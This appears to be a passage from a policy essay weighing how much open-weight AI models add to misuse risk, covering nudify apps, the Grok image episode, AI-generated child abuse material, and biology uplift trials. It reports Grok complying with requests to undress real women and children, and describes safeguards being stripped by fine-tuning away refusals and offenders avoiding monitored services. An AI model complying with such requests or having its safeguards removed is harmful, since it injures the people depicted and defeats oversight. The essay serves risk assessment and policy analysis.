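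According to ISD, operators typically build these tools on open image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. ISD didn't establish which model each of the 181 sites used, so the share of the traffic that depends on open weights is unknown. Some sites may use older face-swapping software, or a closed service whose provider doesn't monitor for misuse.

### Apps that could filter but don't

People can also make these images with apps from Apple's and Google's app stores. Daffalla and colleagues tested 155 phone apps that swap a face from one picture into another. None were advertised as nudify apps, and some were advertised as a way to make funny pictures of friends. With each app, the researchers tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body, using four pairs of images that varied by sex and skin tone. The images were AI-generated to avoid depicting real people.

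All four swaps went through in 109 of the apps (70%). Another 16 blocked some of them, and half of those failed only on people with darker skin. The remaining 30 refused all four. Ordinary app developers can evidently make their apps recognise nudity, but most hadn't made the effort.

All four swaps worked in 80% of the iPhone apps and 59% of the Android ones. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to block prohibited material, while Apple had no specific rule of this kind, which may explain the gap. An app's popularity made no detectable difference.

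These apps complicate the argument that open weights add a lot of risk. Users of a face-swap app never handle the weights, so for them it is a closed service, usually with a protection rate near zero. Someone whose request is refused by a well-run image generator can go to an app store instead, which raises the fallback success q and shrinks the gap for still images. But a face swap needs a nude picture to start from, so it is a poorer substitute for someone who wants a particular scene or a video.

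The host of an open model can also have more control over its use than people assume. Hugging Face lets developers run models on its website in "Spaces", which visitors can use without downloading anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces in June 2026. Researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven of the nine produced the edit.

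AI Forensics also created its own Spaces and monitored what people asked for. It classed 73% of the requests as sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. People looking for an unfiltered image editor may be especially likely to try a new and unknown Space, so these shares don't describe everyone who edits pictures with AI. They are still evidence against the idea that most people use such tools innocently and abuse is only occasional.

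Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking their output. The models in these Spaces run on Hugging Face's own service, so a filter there would work much as it does for a closed model, at least for people who don't download the weights. In a July letter to Hugging Face, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools.

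### Grok, the closed model that complied

Grok, a closed chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the most important counterexample to a simple link between open weights and NCII. Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns, and users can ask it for pictures by mentioning it in a post. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X users got a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests surged. Users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly, where the women could see them.

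*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before.

A widely quoted estimate of the harm, 3 million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The group classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to its table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sampling error is only about one percentage point, so the doubt is about what the group counted.

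The group classed an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. That definition would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, or a beach picture that a woman had requested of herself. It also covers men and children, and nobody can tell from the images who had consented. Three million is therefore an estimate of revealing or suggestive images, and the number made without consent must be lower.

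Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for the *New York Times*. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. Their figure is lower partly because it excludes men and children and partly because they estimated cautiously. It doesn't measure consent directly either, but the way people made the requests suggests that few of the women had agreed. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok in the week to 1 January were replies to somebody else.

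Even the lower figure is very large. Conger and colleagues compare it with one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is inexact, since the forum hosted sexual videos and many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear. Still, Grok is a closed model, and it produced all of these pictures in nine days without users having to get past a safeguard. X also supplied an audience of hundreds of millions, which downloading a model does not provide.

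X limited image generation to paying users by 9 January and announced further restrictions in the middle of the month. AI Forensics had found people in minimal clothing in about half of Grok's images at the end of December. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%. The paywall and a loss of interest may explain some of the fall, so it doesn't directly measure the protection rate. But refusals probably contributed, because many people kept asking. ISD counted more than 33,000 posts in February and over 15,000 in March in which users asked Grok to change a woman's appearance, and found that Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

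The restrictions only partly fixed the problem. Grok still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate website and app kept producing far more explicit material than it had posted on X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found explicit content on the platform. The restrictions also did not undo the harm already done. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that pictures stayed available at their direct URLs even after the posts were gone.

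Keeping weights private therefore does not by itself prevent this misuse. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok's video generator had a smaller share of the discussion in sexual Reddit forums than in general ones. Within weeks, Grok was posting almost half a million images a day, a large part of them sexualised. An estimate of b based on the model being closed, or on how people had used it the month before, would have been badly wrong.

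The episode also shows that a closed provider can restrict a model after release, while a publisher of weights can't restrict copies already downloaded. Suppose xAI had published the weights of the same image model in December. The extra harm might have been small for the first two weeks, since the closed version was refusing so little. It would have grown from the middle of January, when X could make its own version refuse but every downloaded copy would have kept complying. Compared with the Grok website, where the provider left its controls off, the extra harm would have stayed small.

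### Is it too late to do anything?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on the next open image model achieve nothing because capable ones are already in circulation. They compare NCII with digital piracy, where anyone determined can still find a free film. But in research they cite, removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, because casual users gave up.

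Filtering sexual content out of the training data makes a model harder to adapt, but most people who adapt models are app operators or skilled hobbyists, and one of them can adapt a model for everyone else. The filter can also be weak to begin with. The developer of the video model family in the table had reported filtering its training data for sexual content but gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users had retrained the model.

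Filtering is still worth doing when a new model is much better than the old ones. The second generation of Stable Diffusion was filtered, and Civitai had only 186 sexual models based on it, against 37,075 based on the first, so few people had retrained the filtered version. If developers of better models filtered well, some abusers would likewise stay with older tools. That would make little difference for still pictures, which existing tools already produce convincingly, but it would matter more for realistic video, where existing tools are worse. After training, developers can also try to remove a model's ability to make sexual images. Further fine-tuning defeats most such methods, though Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps.

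Moderation by hosting sites affects casual users more directly. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000, according to research described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth of the number deleted, to Hugging Face. They gave the models generic names, so a newcomer can't find one by searching for the person it depicts. Use probably fell less than the number of models did, since people may have saved the most popular ones first, and other copies survive in archives and private collections. Hugging Face also left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

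Hosts can check for misuse without waiting for complaints. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and flags those that can produce NCII. This kind of check can't cover nudify sites that run on their own servers, but those sites also depend on other companies. ISD found that many of them shared hosting and operators, and that the ten largest got a quarter of their visits from search engines. Nudify apps that were easy to find in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026 no longer appeared in the same searches by June.

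The European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed more rules or just had to enforce the ones it already had. For nudify sites, enforcing rules is harder than making them, because the sites' operators can work from countries where the ban doesn't apply.

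## AI-generated child sexual abuse material

Making sexual images of a child can lead to prison, while someone who uses a closed service to make sexual images of an adult may lose only their account. Sexual images of real children are illegal almost everywhere, so people who make them have as much reason to fear that a service will keep a record police could trace as that it will refuse their request.

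Laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) vary by country. The UK bans it whether or not it looks realistic, but not every EU country bans it. A US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM, but not its production.

AI-generated images often involve real children. Offenders alter old abuse images of known victims, or ordinary photographs of children they know. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children reports on its page *Generative AI (GAI)* that it learned of more than 275 direct victims in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

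### Why monitoring deters even when filters fail

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which it finds and gets removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as still the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate CSAM. IWF analysts saw offenders advise one another against cloud services, which run a model on a company's computers. Some communities ban members who try to use them. They cite surveillance, stored data and the chance that someone could link the activity to a person.

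These reasons apply largely regardless of whether the service would refuse. Someone who gets a picture past the filter still leaves the provider with an account, perhaps payment details, and possibly a copy of the picture, which a better detector may find the following year. US companies must by law report suspected CSAM that they become aware of on their systems.

Suppose a filter misses half of all requests, and each picture it lets through has a 2% chance of leading police to the user. If those chances were independent, someone who made 50 pictures would have a 64% chance of being traced. Many people would avoid that service even though its filter is poor. The protection rate b, which includes people whom the service deters, could therefore be much higher than the filter's success rate.

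Running a model on one's own computer removes this deterrent, and only downloadable weights make that possible. An open model on a rented machine can still leave records with the company that owns the machine, so offenders avoid using other people's computers whether the model is open or closed.

The warnings IWF saw come from communities that prioritize anonymity, and other offenders may be less careful. Many are children themselves. In South Korea in 2024, thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated in networks covering more than 200 schools, universities and the military, and IWF notes that more than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. A boy who alters a classmate's photograph may not think about server records, so a refusal would probably do more to stop him.

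Deterrence also depends on what information providers report. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place, including xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies. Users of these services were harder to trace than the offenders assume in their warnings, although NCMEC saw significant improvement from xAI in early 2026.

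Even if monitoring deters offenders completely, the harm the next open model adds depends on how much it improves on what they already have. For someone who will never use a monitored service, b is 1, and the gap per attempt reduces to that improvement, p_o − q. What offenders already have includes every open model released so far, such as the image generators of 2022. If those models already do everything an offender wants, keeping the next one closed prevents very little.

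### Whether new open models still add harm

IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that the total rose by only 14%, so the number of still images must have fallen, from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

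IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that one reason is the release of several open video models in 2025, which offenders took up at once. Analysts had the impression that people who used to make still images were moving to video. These people already had open image models, so the shift is some evidence that a better open model adds harm even when many others are in circulation, as is the jump in uploads after Flux came out. IWF also placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw that year.

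The evidence is weaker than the jump from 13 to 3,443 suggests. IWF doesn't record which model produced each item, so the link to open models is based on what its analysts noticed. It also cautions that its totals depend on where they search and what the public reports. The 8,029 items came from 491 reports, or about 16 each, so one large collection can noticeably change a year's figure. Still images have since increased again, which a move from pictures to video can't explain. IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, while Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* gives a count of 4,512 for all of 2025.

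The counts also don't measure what share of the material comes from open models. IWF can't see pictures that people generate at home and never share, or much of what they exchange over encrypted networks, so the counts undercount local use in particular. But IWF's analysts watch forums where users of open models gather, which could make those models look more dominant than they are. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

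Hosted services have also contributed. In 2025 the IWF found "companion" sites that offered explicit conversations with simulated child characters and could generate criminal images alongside the chat. Members of the public had reached these sites by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media. The following winter, the closed chatbot Grok posted sexualised images, including some of children. The companion sites may run on open models, as many nudify sites do, so they can't simply be counted as misuse of closed models.

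AI still accounts for a small part of the problem. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of CSAM or links to it in 2025, and fewer than 0.2% contained realistic AI-generated material. Someone who only wants to look at abuse images can find them without AI, and viewing them does its own harm to the children in them. But existing material is no substitute for someone who wants images of a particular child, so a new model adds more risk for that child than the overall volume of CSAM would suggest.

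### What the CyberTipline figures count

Arguments about AI and child abuse often cite a much larger number, which comes from NCMEC's CyberTipline, the US system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation. The CyberTipline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's own breakdown shows that most of the 2025 reports did not involve AI-generated images. The figures below are minimums, so they add up to slightly less than the total.

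| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in Amazon's AI training data | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data, other than Amazon's reports | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it | 30,000 |
| Users putting an existing abuse file into an AI tool, with no written request included | 145,000 |
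| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what kind | 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026) attributes the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". Amazon had been scanning the data it used to train models for matches with known abuse images, and it ticked the box each time it reported a match. It later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and that it had deliberately made the scan over-inclusive, which produced many false positives. For half a year, newspapers and a Senate press release treated the reports as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated images.

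NCMEC also gives a figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. This figure is more useful, but about four-fifths of it, or 145,000 reports, concerns users who put existing abuse material into an AI tool that could alter it. That is serious, but the reports don't show how many new images the tools produced. Only about 7,000 reports clearly concern people who made or had AI-generated images.

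None of these figures can be used to compare open models with closed ones. Companies filed more than 99% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025, and a company can only report what it detects. A careful offender who runs an open model at home generates no report unless the images later reach a platform that detects them. A closed service that monitors its users well generates thousands of reports, so ranking models by report count would make the best-monitored services look the most dangerous.

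Tens of thousands of the reports describe people trying to generate CSAM on services that could see what they were doing, so the fear of being traced evidently doesn't deter everyone. One person can account for many reports, and nobody can count the people who were deterred. The reports gave investigators a chance to find some of those users, a chance they would not have had if the users had run models locally.

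### Laws that act on the model

Until recently, most law in this area applied to images. In the UK it was a crime to make or possess AI-generated CSAM, but not to possess a model customised to produce it. Offenders share and sell such models. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 of them in one place, some of which reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap by criminalising making or adapting anything, including a program or a service, for creating child sexual abuse images, and possessing or supplying something made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years. A hosting company isn't liable if it didn't know what a user had stored and promptly removes it once it finds out. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence was still not in force in late August.

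Publishing a general-purpose image model is not an offence under these sections, even if its developer could foresee that someone would adapt it. The government's factsheet on the Act says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. The offence therefore applies to what people do with the weights after they are published.

That means it can still work once the weights are public. Police who find a customised model on a seized computer will be able to charge its owner even if they find no images, and a host that learns of one will have a strong reason to delete it. This also restores some of the fear of being caught that people lose when they run models locally. However, police first need a reason to search the computer. The same Act lets border officers require travellers whom they reasonably suspect of carrying CSAM to unlock their devices,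 but their scan detects only images that British police already have on file, so it would miss a newly generated one.

Safety testing has to happen before a model is released, but producing CSAM is a crime even for a developer testing whether a model can generate it. The Act lets ministers authorise organisations to possess these image generators for purposes such as testing. The IWF has offered to do this work, but it points out that companies have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share the results.

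A closed provider can act on a bad test result at any time, but the publisher of an open model can use it only before release or to improve the next version. The test also needs to cover customised versions of the model. Developers of both kinds can also check training data for abuse images, as Amazon did, but only before they train the model.

The EU is moving towards an offence similar to the British one. In June 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed on an updated directive against child sexual abuse. It would criminalise designing or adapting AI systems to produce CSAM, and distributing such systems, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The Parliament's civil liberties committee was due to endorse the deal on 4 November. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for late November lists no vote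 on it among the session's highlights, so the directive was probably still awaiting final approval at the start of December. Member states would then have to write it into national law.

A separate EU proposal would require internet companies to detect, report and remove CSAM. It was still unfinished when the EU agreed on the directive in June. This detection works on images wherever they were made, so open weights don't defeat it, but it can't find images that never leave the computer where they were made.

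Unlike either offence, the EU's new ban on nudification tools can apply to developers who did not intend to produce abuse images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the ban, under the deal reached in May, also covers CSAM and prohibits placing an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Regulators will have to decide what counts as reasonable for a model whose users can remove its safeguards. A demanding standard could change how developers prepare their next open models, but it would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

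## Biological weapons

The usual argument that open weights add little to the risk of biological weapons is that language models learned their biology from papers and textbooks anyone can read, so refusing to repeat them protects nobody. On this view, most would-be attackers fail because they lack the materials or the laboratory skill to use them, and a chatbot supplies neither.

History gives the argument some support. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cite a database that lists 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, out of 209,706 attacks of all kinds, or about 0.02% (the report mistakenly prints 0.0001%). The median death toll of those 36 attacks was zero. They also mention the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which failed with a biological weapon because its members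 didn't understand the bacterium they were working with. That fits the argument about skill, but it also suggests that a patient expert tutor might have helped them.

### The first experiments

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested open weights in particular. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, and asked them to find out how someone could obtain a virus from a past pandemic. Participants put openly malicious questions to Meta's open model Llama 2, which almost always refused, and to a copy that an outside developer had fine-tuned, for about $200, to answer anything. After one to three hours, nobody had all the information they needed, though one person came close. All but one participant said the altered copy had been much more helpful.

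The researchers chose the malicious wording deliberately so that Meta's version would stand in for a future model whose safeguards never fail. They therefore compared near-perfect refusal with no refusal at all. They had no group that used only the internet, because they were studying what happens when someone removes the safeguards. As a result, there is no way to tell how far the same 17 people would have got with a search engine, so the experiment does not measure q, the fallback success in the formula.

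Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that even if the information is available elsewhere, a model makes it quicker to understand it and judge what is feasible, and that this ease affects what people attempt. This is plausible, but they did not test it against an internet-only group. Their main conclusion also concerns more capable future models, so it rests on extrapolation.

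Other early work had the same weakness. *Propaganda or Science* checked the biological citations in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open language models. Apart from statements by Anthropic about data it hadn't published, the citations all led back to a single experiment without a control group.

In 2023, Mouton and colleagues had teams of three researchers play attackers and plan a biological attack, with seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four of the 12 main teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out.

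With so few teams, the comparison could have missed a real benefit. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the result is compatible with an improvement of three-quarters of a point. Scores varied far more than that between teams, from 1.25 to 5.24, counting three extra teams that the researchers added to test different backgrounds.

The bigger problem for judging open weights, though, is that the models still refused some requests. One declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. Someone with downloaded weights would have used a copy that didn't refuse. Neither study compared such a copy with internet access alone, because Gopal and colleagues had no internet-only group and Mouton and colleagues used only models that still had their refusals.

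OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came closer to combining the two. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. The biologists got a version that didn't refuse requests. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders who didn't know who had used the model marked the answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

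The students may have gained less because they knew too little to use the model well, or because they didn't have the version without refusals.

In March 2024, Walsh argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the RAND and OpenAI studies shouldn't be treated as conclusive and were more useful as a guide to designing better studies. That seems right. The two studies show only that any help from the models was too small for them to detect, though people have often quoted them as evidence that models don't help. Both also tested only written answers. If laboratory skill is the bottleneck, a study has to test laboratory work to find out whether a model helps with it.

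### Facts, troubleshooting and hands-on skill

The evidence supports the premise that the information is public, at least for facts. OpenAI noticed from its participants' searches that papers with detailed methods were easier to find than it had expected, even for dangerous pathogens. One of the RAND teams said its model saved time but offered nothing that wasn't in the literature.

Troubleshooting is a different kind of help, because published methods describe what happens when everything works and don't explain why a beginner's attempt failed. Beginners have traditionally got that explanation from a supervisor or colleague. Lab work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to recognise by eye that cells are unhealthy.

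By 2025 models were very good at troubleshooting experiments, at least in writing. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that every leading model beat human experts at troubleshooting. The best model scored nearly 90% higher than the experts, who averaged 44%. By mid-2025 models also beat experts on questions that included photographs like those a confused beginner might take.

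Trials with human users also show large gains on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four sets that experts also attempted, novices with a model beat experts without one. This comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

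The UK AI Security Institute ran its own trial, in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. The probability of success rose by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 54% of the group with a model would have, which is 2.7 times the share.

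Trained people seem to benefit too. Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a written planning task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic again found a significant benefit for experts, with average scores of 0.64 compared with 0.37, although even the best plans weren't fully viable.

These gains don't directly measure the gap between open and closed models, because Zhang and colleagues' novices used closed models with safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse. The questions read like ordinary biology, so the providers had little reason to refuse them. If real misusers can get troubleshooting help the same way, the gap is small because the protection rate is low, as in the hypothetical case of misuse that the provider can't recognise. But a real project would involve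 many connected requests, which are easier for a provider to notice than separate exam questions. Some providers have also greatly strengthened their biological safeguards since the study.

A high test score is also weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. Novices have to work out what went wrong and what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is false. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices didn't get all the help the models could give. Written tests also don't cover hands-on lab work. A low score on a skill that an attacker would need is fairly good evidence that the model can't help much, but a high score doesn't by itself show that it can.

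### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer, or short tasks. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on producing a virus, using harmless materials. They got safety training and an inventory of supplies, but no instructions. The models ran without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights than the RAND study.

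The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). At first glance this is surprising, because the models beat most virologists on written tests.

The trial's result is less decisive than it sounds, because almost everyone in both groups failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

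The partial results favour the AI group. On the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers split the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them the share of people who completed the stage was higher in the AI group.

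After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.6). For the three core tasks combined, the estimate was 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35). Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, this second estimate implies about two extra successes for every 100 novices, with a range from two fewer to nine more.

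This figure is a rough upper limit on the open-closed gap for models of that generation, because real misusers could also use older open models, which the internet group didn't have. It doesn't include any gain from fine-tuning the model for biology, or any additional people who might try because of an open release.

A 1.4-fold gain per task could compound over a long project. If each of five independent steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become more than five times as likely to succeed. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the estimate for the three core tasks together was no higher than for one typical task. But that estimate has a wide range, and participants did the tasks separately, with the materials and a working laboratory provided. A real attacker would have to obtain those first. If obtaining either is nearly impossible, the project stays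 unlikely however much the model helps with the other steps.

The reasons the models helped so little may not last. They gave good step-by-step guidance for routine work, but for a task that depended on detailed design, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a photograph. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone work conveys tacit knowledge better than reading does. Later models make fewer mistakes, and people are getting used to sharing images with them.

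It is unclear whether practice with a model helps novices. The UK AI Security Institute found in its internal laboratory studies that novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed, but it gave no figures. Hong and colleagues saw no such relationship on the one task where they could test it.

The trial is therefore decent evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026, when people can download open models that are much more capable than the closed ones it tested. It also provides no evidence about people with some laboratory training, who already have part of the tacit knowledge and may be better able to use advice.

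### What OpenAI learned from altering gpt-oss

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are of limited use when anyone can train the model to stop refusing. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI instead tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it.

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, its researchers first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. They then trained two versions to do as well as possible, one in biology with a web browser and the other at hacking exercises.

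OpenAI compared an altered version of its open model gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

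The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained further generally scored slightly higher than the other open models. On SecureBio's tests it led DeepSeek R1 by three to five points. On most tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't given the rival models the same extra training, which would probably have narrowed the gap further.

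In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model already complied with the requests, so the training had no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. On every test, o3 equalled or beat all versions of gpt-oss. None of the models completed a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level exercises.

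OpenAI concluded that releasing the model might add a little biological capability but wouldn't substantially advance what open models could do, and this contributed to its decision to release it. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it disclosed results for and against its conclusion and listed ways it could have underestimated the model.

The small lead over other open models suggests a small open-closed gap for this release, but only because other developers had already published their models. If DeepSeek and the others had kept theirs closed, the gap would have been larger with the same test scores. The study is therefore not evidence that open weights in general add little biological risk. If ten successive releases each multiplied a misuser's chance of success by 1.1, together they would multiply it by about 2.6. OpenAI made a similar point when it warned that developers should consider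 absolute as well as marginal risk.

A large lead wouldn't prove a large gap either, since a closed service might have given nearly everyone the same help.

The altered gpt-oss was somewhat less capable than a version of o3 with its refusals removed, but ordinary customers can't use that version. An attacker may get more out of a weaker model that answers everything than out of a stronger one with good safeguards, so this comparison doesn't measure how much risk the open weights add. That would have required comparing the altered gpt-oss with gpt-oss offered as a closed service, with refusals and monitoring.

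Worst-case tests may also become less reassuring as models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule this out for later models. That would be a bigger problem for a publisher of open weights, who can't tighten controls after release.

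### Leaving biology out of the training data

A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge it withholds, so fine-tuning can bring it out cheaply. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Someone who then removes the model's refusals gets less dangerous information from it. Restoring the knowledge requires collecting the missing documents and training on them, which takes more expertise and money than training a model to comply. In the formula, successful filtering lowers p_o and therefore the harm a release can add.

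OpenAI filtered hazardous biological content out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see what the halving had achieved, it compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had trained on the full datasets. With both models trained to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had evidently made little difference.

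This is a weak test of filtering, though, because removing half of a large body of biology text still leaves a lot, and a fact that appears in many documents will remain in the other half. OpenAI took the result as a hopeful sign that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. It also conceded that adding back the specific documents it had filtered out could make the model more dangerous, but it didn't test this.

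The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can stop a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, but says it is still unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be in practice.

Filtering is difficult partly because the most worrying help may not come from dangerous documents. A model can learn to troubleshoot from ordinary biology, and removing enough of it to make a difference would make the model worse for students and vaccine researchers. Filtering also can't stop a model with a web browser from reading papers that its developer left out of the training data. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's altered biology model came from ending refusals and from the browser. Filtering seems most promising for specialised knowledge that is hard to find online and that few legitimate users need. It helps least where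 the information is public, but the gap between open and closed models was already small there.

### Biological design models

Everything so far concerns general language models. Scientists also use specialised models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, to propose new designs or predict how a change will affect a molecule. This helps them develop medicines and vaccines, but some of the same predictions could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

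The open-closed gap is harder to estimate for these models because many are open and have no closed equivalent. Nobody has run the same model as a monitored service and seen how many misusers that stops, so b is unknown. It might be low because these models usually take a sequence as input, not a question in words, so a provider would have to infer the purpose from the molecule. The provider could vet customers or check requests against known dangerous sequences, but a new design may not resemble any of them, and a vaccine researcher may need the same prediction as an attacker.

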